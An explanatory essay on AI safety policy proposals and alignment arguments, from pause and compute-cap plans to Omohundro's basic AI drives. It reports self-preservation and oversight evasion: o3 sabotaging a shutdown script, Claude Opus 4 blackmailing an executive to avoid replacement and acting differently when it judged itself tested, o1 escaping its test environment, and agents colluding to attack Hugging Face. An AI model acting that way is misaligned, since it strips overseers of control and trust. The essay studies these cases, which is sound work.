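Developers would also have to be free to use everything that had accumulated as soon as the pause ended. The size of the jump would depend on how much growth continued during the pause. If the compute available for a single training run kept growing fourfold a year, it would be sixteen times larger after a two-year pause, but if growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, it would only slightly more than double. Raising the permitted limit in steps would avoid a jump, provided that governments could still enforce the limit. Elmore cited a study by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's group, which had looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. That is some evidence against a jump, but few other technologies have depended on one input as heavily as AI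 depends on computing power.

A jump would be more dangerous than gradual progress because people would have less time to notice and correct problems. Elmore partly agreed, accepting that if developers were already very close to a dangerous model, someone might be able to build it during the pause with spare chips and a small algorithmic improvement. She concluded that a pause should start early, with a wide safety margin. By her reasoning, the margin has shrunk with every advance since 2024, and a pause that began now would need much closer monitoring.

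The overhang would make a pause harmful overall only if the pause also did little good. Elmore complained that people who raise this objection imagine the world stopping and restarting with nothing else changed, when governments could use the time to pass laws and researchers could work on safety. Many safety researchers at AI companies reply that they need the most advanced models to test their methods on. Elmore was suspicious of a research method that also earns its users billions of dollars, and said that if researchers can learn whether a system is safe only by building it, it may already be too dangerous to build. Even so, an early pause would leave some safety methods untested on the systems they are meant for. Overall, the overhang is a weak reason to reject a pause, though it does justify planning how the pause would end.

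### Slowing down at human level

Ryan Greenblatt discussed a later stopping point for twenty minutes in September 2024, under the heading "Slowing down around human-level AI". The Future of Life Institute notes do not include his argument, but an earlier heading, "AI control as a bridge to alignment", suggests he argued partly that systems of roughly human ability could do much of the research needed to make stronger ones safe, while people could still contain them if they proved untrustworthy. Compared with Elmore's pause, this plan gives researchers real systems to study and much extra labour.

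It also postpones restraint until companies and governments would find it hardest to accept. An AI that could do a researcher's job would be enormously valuable, and whoever kept going might gain a decisive lead. The time available to decide depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff is slow, as Patel of the Dwarkesh Podcast has tended to think, partly because progress relies on data from human experts, governments could still have time to negotiate after human-level AI arrived. If it is as fast as Greenblatt expects, they would need an agreement, and a way to verify it, beforehand.

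### "A Narrow Path"

Andrea Miotti brought such a scheme to the podcast in October 2024. *A Narrow Path* divides it into three phases:

- Phase 0, "Safety": countries pass laws and build institutions strong enough to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.
- Phase 1, "Stability": an international system keeps those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states.
- Phase 2, "Flourishing": scientists learn to measure and predict machine intelligence, then use that knowledge to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

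Miotti told Docker that the 20-year figure was partly meant to make planners check whether their measures would work for that long. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, he set out three prohibitions to accompany licences for large models.

The plan forbids AI that improves other AI, because such a system might escape any other limit. The ban covers what Miotti called "found systems", which emerge from mathematical optimisation instead of human-written code. OpenAI could not use GPT-4 to contribute considerably to building GPT-5, but it could use AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5, and Nvidia could use AI to design chips. Miotti admitted that courts would have to settle the cases in between.

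AI that can break out of its environment is also forbidden. Miotti pointed to a test of OpenAI's o1 model a month earlier. Testers had given o1 an accidentally broken computer-security puzzle, and it gained access to the system running the test, started a new copy of the puzzle and solved it.

Finally, developers may not build "unbounded" AI, meaning systems whose limits they cannot state in advance. AlphaFold would pass easily because it only predicts the structures of proteins. The developer of a general chatbot would have to show that the chatbot lacked particular dangerous abilities, for example by proving that its training data contained no chemistry.

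Verification is easiest for hardware. Large data centres use a lot of power and are hard to hide, and Miotti proposed capping the computing power of each one so that cheating would take a long time. If the cap were 10^18 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years. A country that secretly installed ten times the permitted chips would still need almost four months, during which inspectors might catch it. It could instead spread the work over many sites, but slow connections between them make this inefficient.

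Chips might eventually do some of the checking. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, describes several ways this could work in *Keep the Future Human*. A metered chip would stop after a permitted number of operations unless a regulator renewed its licence. Attested training would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used to train a model.

The prohibitions are harder to verify than the caps. An inspector can count chips but cannot easily see whether an engineer asked a model to redesign its successor. Attested training would not reveal who had the idea for the code, either. Miotti acknowledged that better algorithms also let developers do more within a fixed cap. He suggested comparing AI systems with human remote workers and treating any system that did better as though it had crossed the compute threshold. This would catch an efficiency breakthrough,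 although perhaps only after someone had built the system.

The politics are at least as difficult. Miotti wants an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a joint laboratory that would share its safe discoveries with every signatory. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* compares the plan with China's record in regulating technology, finance and energy, and questions whether national regulators there could have the "adequate independence from political decision-making" that the plan calls for. Miotti answers critics of such treaties by pointing to past agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and human cloning, and warns that the alternative to cooperation is war between nuclear powers. Those precedents show that rival states can sometimes agree to give up a technology. They are weaker evidence that states will comply, since Miotti himself said that states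 had sometimes defected from the biological weapons ban.

Hammond's essay partly supports the idea that restraint is possible. He regards the wider spread of AI as inevitable but superintelligence as "an ideological goal", pursued by two or three American companies that could choose otherwise. If he is right, the United States could do much alone before any treaty existed, though it would still have to worry about China catching up.

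### Barnes on preparing society

Tom Barnes, who spoke to Docker in September 2024, had spent part of that year on secondment to the British government as an expert on AI policy. The experience convinced him that governments were unprepared. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, which summarises his 140-page report, asks donors to fund greater global resilience, more capable governments, coordination between the major players and technical safety research. Only coordination depends on rivals reaching agreement. A country benefits from hiring its own experts or improving its defences against cyberattacks even if no other country changes course. Barnes's programme is therefore easier to start than Miotti's, but it would offer little protection against the superintelligence that Miotti fears.

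Future of Life Institute's *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World* (2024) lists a nine-minute segment on spending on safety and capabilities but gives no figures. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, estimates that donors gave $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That puts AI safety philanthropy at roughly $450–750 million. Miotti spoke of companies investing tens of billions of dollars in superintelligence, and even $20 billion would be 27 to 44 times as much. The comparison leaves out what companies and governments spend on safety, so the true ratio is probably lower.

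Barnes blames the imbalance partly on incentives, since AI companies keep the profits while society bears much of the risk. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize with Besiroglu, disputed this in a comment on Barnes (2024), in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Barnett argued that well-informed AI developers would have no reason to race, because they would die in a catastrophe too. In his view, the real problem is that nobody can predict what AI will do. But a developer who accepts a small chance of death in return for great wealth imposes the same chance on billions of people who get no such reward. Elmore made a similar point when she told Docker that the heads of AI companies are more willing to take risks than the public. Research would help reduce the ignorance that makes the problem worse, but it would not remove the incentive.

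### The proposals in 2026

By December 2026, no treaty limited AI training, and President Trump had revoked Biden's order, including its compute threshold. But the proposals had gained more prominent supporters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training runs, track chips and restrict dangerous research. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors proposed slowing the development of superintelligence so that it took, in Larsen's words, "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Their plan is closer to Greenblatt's slowdown than to Elmore's pause. Later that month, in an interview with the NonZero Newsletter (2026), Elmore discussed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by leading figures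 in AI, including whether the letter had asked for too little.

Barnes's approach has advanced on a small scale. The catastrophic-risks fund at his employer, Founders Pledge, gave over $1 million to frontier AI projects in the first half of 2026, according to *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*. The fund cited Mythos's ability to break into computer networks without human help.

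Miotti's central prohibition, on AI improving AI, has fared worst. Companies now rely on the practice, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to it. Miotti returned to the podcast in February 2026 for *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)*. His organisation has distanced itself from campaigns against data centres. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that a ban on new American data centres would still leave companies able to build dangerous AI, and that governments should prohibit superintelligence itself. A ban on superintelligence would interfere less with ordinary AI, but it would be harder to enforce than a limit on buildings or chips, because developers still cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

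## Alignment, and the award to Moor, Friedman and Omohundro

On 8 December 2024, at a private event in San Francisco, FLI gave its annual Future of Life Award to three people who had worked on the ethics and safety of computing. They were James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, Batya Friedman, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Washington, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. Moor's award was posthumous. The award is meant for people who made the present much better without much recognition at the time. Each winner receives $50,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future of Life Award*. Tallinn also co-founded FLI.

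Earlier awards went to people who had helped to prevent a nuclear strike, eradicate smallpox or save the ozone layer, while the 2024 winners had contributed ideas about a danger that was still growing. In the press release *Future Of Life Award 2024* (Future of Life Institute, 2024), the institute's Emilia Javorsky credits them with giving scientists, policymakers and campaigners "the requisite vocabulary and frameworks" to keep up with the technology.

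None of the podcast's 2024 episodes was about the award. Omohundro had been a guest in October 2023, soon after he and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, published a paper on AI systems with mathematically provable safety. FLI supported *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, a December 2024 episode of Neil deGrasse Tyson's science show StarTalk.

### Policy vacuums and value sensitive design

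Moor's article *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) explains why computers raise so many new ethical questions. Most machines do one job, but programmers can make a computer do anything they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. Moor called this "logical malleability". Because of it, people keep finding new uses for computers, often before any law or custom covers them, and he called the resulting gap a "policy vacuum". One of his examples was software copying. Before lawmakers could write a sensible rule, they had to decide whether a program was more like a text, which someone can own, or more like an idea, which nobody can. Lawmakers who adopted compute thresholds had a similar problem, because they had to define a dangerous model before they could regulate one.

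Moor also warned that programs can hide the values of the people who write them. American Airlines' reservation system sometimes recommended the company's own flights when better ones were available, and customers could not see the bias. Friedman's *value sensitive design* is a method for dealing with such values while engineers are still designing a product. It combines three kinds of investigation:

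- Conceptual: designers work out whom the technology will affect and which values are at stake. They include indirect stakeholders, such as hospital patients whose records the staff enter into a system that the patients never use.
- Empirical: designers interview, survey or observe those people.
- Technical: designers examine which features of the technology support or undermine the values, and change them if necessary.

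On StarTalk, Friedman described applying the approach to a policy. A committee in Washington State was updating its principles for technology in the courts and asked her lab to help it reach a wider range of people. The lab showed the draft to panels of former prisoners, immigrants, rural residents and court administrators. People told the researchers that if the state was going to deny them parole, they wanted to hear it from a human, not an AI. The committee added principles on human contact, and the state's supreme court approved them.

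Tyson asked how anyone could trust the ethics of the people in the room, since designers in the American South 170 years ago might have set out to get more work from slaves. Friedman answered that the enslaved people would also have been stakeholders, and that the method gives no group's views more power than another's. Giving groups equal power is itself a moral commitment, although she says the method does not depend on any particular ethical theory. The method does not settle what to do when the groups still disagree after everyone has spoken.

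The same question comes up in alignment. Liron Shapira's April 2024 episode has a nine-minute segment titled "Alignment to which values?" (Future of Life Institute, *Liron Shapira on Superintelligence Goals*, 2024). But value sensitive design depends on engineers being able to build in the values they have chosen. They may not be able to do this with advanced AI, and Omohundro's work helps explain why that would be dangerous.

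### The basic AI drives

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous without careful design. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will appear unless designers counteract it. The argument has five steps:

1. The system has a goal, and it chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. It understands the world well enough to predict what would happen if someone switched it off or changed its goal.
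3. For almost any goal, a shutdown or a change of goal would mean achieving less of the original one, and more money, energy or computing power would mean achieving more.
4. The system will therefore tend to protect itself and its goal and to acquire resources, even though nobody asked it to.
5. People need some of the same resources and sometimes need to switch a system off. Unless its design prevents this, a capable system will come into conflict with them.

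The first step comes from economics. In a talk on the same subject, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro considers a machine that plays both chess and checkers and has to decide which to play. It needs a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. The machine can then choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A machine with inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, could pay for one exchange after another and end up where it began. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving systems to become more like the rational agents of economic theory.

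A system can have a reason to resist being switched off even if it attaches no value to its own survival. Suppose a chess program expects to win 100 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it plays any of them. Its expected total is 90 wins. If it can disable the switch by giving up one game, its expected total rises to 99. In general, resistance is worthwhile whenever *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *V* is the value of what the system would otherwise achieve and *c* is the value it loses by resisting. This suggests a remedy, because a system that counts disobedience as a large enough loss will leave the switch alone.

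There are exceptions even without such a remedy. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that might destroy itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goal.

The main objection is that today's AI does not fit the argument's first step. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model. It learns from human text, and its developers then train it to be helpful and follow instructions, including instructions to stop. Most users have only met a cooperative assistant, not a single-minded maximiser. One reply is that the argument does not require an explicit utility function, only a system that reliably steers towards some result. Developers reward models for doing this on longer and longer tasks, and an assistant interrupted halfway through a job will achieve less of it. On this view, the drives are a matter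 of degree, and researchers can look for them in experiments.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 by giving it a series of maths problems and warning it partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script even though Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, it did so far more often. This fits Omohundro's account quite well, since the model had a task to finish and an explicit order made resistance less likely. It is weaker evidence of any general concern for survival, because training on maths problems may simply have taught o3 to get around obstacles to finishing them.

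Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a more elaborate test. Researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not show how it would behave in an ordinary office. Another version asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It tried blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This difference counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction.

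### Shapira on goals

Shapira's interview has segments called "Why would AI develop dangerous goals?" and "Goal-completeness", each about three minutes long. The term "goal-completeness" comes from his essay *Goal-completeness is like Turing-completeness for AGI* (2023), published four months earlier. A goal-complete AI can take any goal as input and produce actions that effectively steer the future towards it.

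The name refers to Turing-complete computers, which can run any program. In the 1970s, an arcade game such as *Breakout* ran on purpose-built circuits. General-purpose chips then became so cheap that manufacturers put them in nearly every device, and Shapira notes that an electric toothbrush now has the same basic architecture as the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon. He expects AI to converge in the same way on systems that can pursue any goal. He thinks people who dismissed the dangers of AI by pointing to the limits of GPT-4 made the same mistake as someone judging the future of computing by *Breakout*.

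One commenter on the essay objected that no system can be good at pursuing every goal. The "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics show that, averaged over all possible goals, no method of optimisation beats acting at random. Shapira replied that the same pedantic objection would apply to computers, since most possible programs are useless and no real machine could run them. Humans can make progress towards a far wider range of goals than other animals can, and his concept requires only that difference. His reply seems right, because the theorems give equal weight to countless goals that nobody would ever have.

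An engineer raised a more practical objection, citing a water heater whose designer had not trusted the microcontroller to switch off the heating element and had added a fuse to cut the power if the heater got too hot. The commenter expected engineers to treat AI with the same suspicion, using the simplest model that would do the job and physically limiting what it could affect. Shapira answered that general systems would eventually be more reliable than narrow ones, so people would use them anyway. Developers have since moved in the direction he predicted, building general models that work as agents on many kinds of task. Some still limit what the models can affect, but competition gives them a reason to relax those limits.

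However, a chip that can run any program runs whichever one it is given. By the same analogy, an AI that can pursue any goal might pursue only the goals its users give it, including the goal of stopping on request. Shapira's essay gives good reasons to expect AI with general abilities, but to conclude that such AI would be dangerous, one also needs Omohundro's argument and some reason to think that developers will fail to install the goals they intend.

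### Yampolskiy on control

Roman Yampolskiy thinks they are bound to fail eventually. His February 2024 episode covers whether AI will be aligned by default and whether anyone can verify its behaviour. His paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) explains more fully what control would mean, with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "implicit" control it waits for a safe place. An "aligned" car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under "delegated" control the car does not wait for an order, and might take the passenger to a gym because it has decided they need exercise. At each stage the passenger is safer from their own bad orders but has less say over what happens. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both full safety and full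 control.

He also made a simpler argument in an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast about the environment and society, where he compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine" that could never make a mistake, even after being hacked. If a system had a 0.1% chance of failing each day, it would have less than a 3% chance of getting through ten years without a failure. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he said he saw no good long-term outcome for humanity if anyone built general superintelligence.

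This reasoning assumes that one failure is enough. Aircraft, banks and power grids also fail sometimes, and people repair them and carry on. In Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, argues that detecting failures matters more than preventing them, and that humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence. Yampolskiy would presumably answer that a superintelligence could prevent the repair. So they disagree about whether people could still respond after the first serious failure, which depends on how much more capable the system is than everything defending against it.

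Yampolskiy also makes the stronger claim that safe general superintelligence may be "a mathematical impossibility", according to The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*. Computer science does show that no procedure can check every possible program for a given kind of behaviour, but engineers can restrict themselves to programs written so that checking is possible. Omohundro puts his hope in this approach. He told StarTalk that only mathematical proof and the laws of physics are certain to hold against a sufficiently powerful AI, and that AI should help to design hardware with proven limits. When one of the hosts compared this to asking a prisoner to design the cell, Omohundro agreed, but said that AI without goals of its own could do the design work and that proofs would rule out a hidden back door.

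Omohundro expected AI to become a superhuman mathematician within two or three years, and its progress in proving new theorems since then has largely confirmed this. Specifying what to prove is harder, because nobody has stated exactly what it means for an AI to do no harm. Engineers can state exactly what it means for a chip to stop after a certain number of operations, so his method looks more promising for the metered chips that FLI's Anthony Aguirre has proposed than for alignment.

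By 2026 Yampolskiy could also point to real incidents. An editor's summary in The Singju Post (2026) reports his view that current models already deceive people and try to preserve themselves. The description of his interview on The Great Simplification cites a "recent multi-agent jailbreak" as early evidence of AI evading oversight. This is probably the July 2026 break-in, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored.

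The agents went after information because it would help with their task, which is close to what Omohundro predicted. The incident also shows that containment can fail at a leading company. But outsiders investigated it and reconstructed what the agents had done, so it does not show that people had permanently lost control.

### Leahy on AI that is "grown"

The November 2024 episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (Future of Life Institute, 2024) spends more than twenty minutes on the idea that "AI is grown, not written". Programmers write an ordinary program line by line. For a language model, they write a training procedure, which starts with billions of random numbers and has the model predict the next piece of a text. The procedure adjusts each number slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished model consists of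 these numbers, so when it behaves badly, there is no faulty line to find and correct.

Few people in the industry dispute this description. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) calls the models' inner workings a black box even to the people who build them. Trott observes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that this opacity is hard to convey because people assume humans can explain anything they make.

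Leahy's conclusion is more controversial. He told The Great Simplification (2025) that if a more intelligent species wanted humanity's resources, he would expect it to win. Readers of *The Compendium*, the document he discussed with Docker, objected that the stronger party does not always take control. In most countries, generals obey the government even though no civilian agency could resist their weapons. Others answered that a coup requires many people to cooperate, and soldiers who hear of a plot can report it, whereas copies of one AI model might share the same values and have little reason to betray each other. The Hugging Face incident gives that answer some support. Leahy's comparison also assumes that AI would want the resources. This is hard to rule out when people do not understand how a model works, but their ignorance is not evidence that it is likely.

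Researchers have tried to reduce the ignorance through *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. Their results so far partly support Leahy. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the team would shift its focus from fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety tools that could pay off within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

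How much this matters depends on whether alignment requires understanding how a model works internally. Barak says that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. He defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance", which developers can test by observing behaviour. The blackmail experiment exposes a weakness in testing behaviour alone. If a model acts differently when it concludes that it is being tested, good results may be weak evidence of how it acts elsewhere, and even an imperfect monitor of its internal activity would be useful.

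Ryan Greenblatt instead looks for ways to get useful work safely from AI that its developers do not trust. That work could include alignment research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic report an encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

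As the title indicates, these were failures that people already knew how to measure, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. There would be no reliable score for the deception that worries Leahy and Yampolskiy. AI has done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of ideas for safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third below it. So for now, people have to decide which problems the automated researchers should work on.

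### Hammond on superintelligence as a choice

Samuel Hammond spent eight minutes of his August 2024 episode on "Superintelligence as an ideological goal". In his essay, he writes that creating a superintelligence would be "inherently dangerous and destabilizing", however easy or hard alignment turns out to be. Unlike Shapira, he thinks AI would reach superintelligence only because a few companies chose to pursue it.

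Others have since made similar criticisms of the companies. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport blames "ideological commitments to superintelligence" for reckless experiments by laboratories that could be making useful products. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Newport agrees with Hammond about the companies' motives but not about the risk, because he does not believe that superintelligence is coming.

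In *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went through Hammond's claims. He agreed that superintelligence is dangerous and not inevitable, but doubted that ideology is the main reason for pursuing it. He expected superintelligence to be extremely difficult to avoid entirely, and asked how long the leading companies would remain free to choose as the pressure on them grew.

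Omohundro said on StarTalk that OpenAI began as a nonprofit focused on safety, but needed money after Elon Musk left and became more commercial. Some of its researchers left to found Anthropic, which was meant to be safer still but also became more commercial. He said that commercial, political and military forces all push towards faster progress, even though everyone wants safety. The founders' ideals may explain why these companies set out to build superintelligence, but his account suggests that these pressures are now enough to keep the work going. A company that uses AI to improve its next model gains an advantage over its rivals, whether or not anyone there believes in superintelligence, and would lose that advantage if it stopped.
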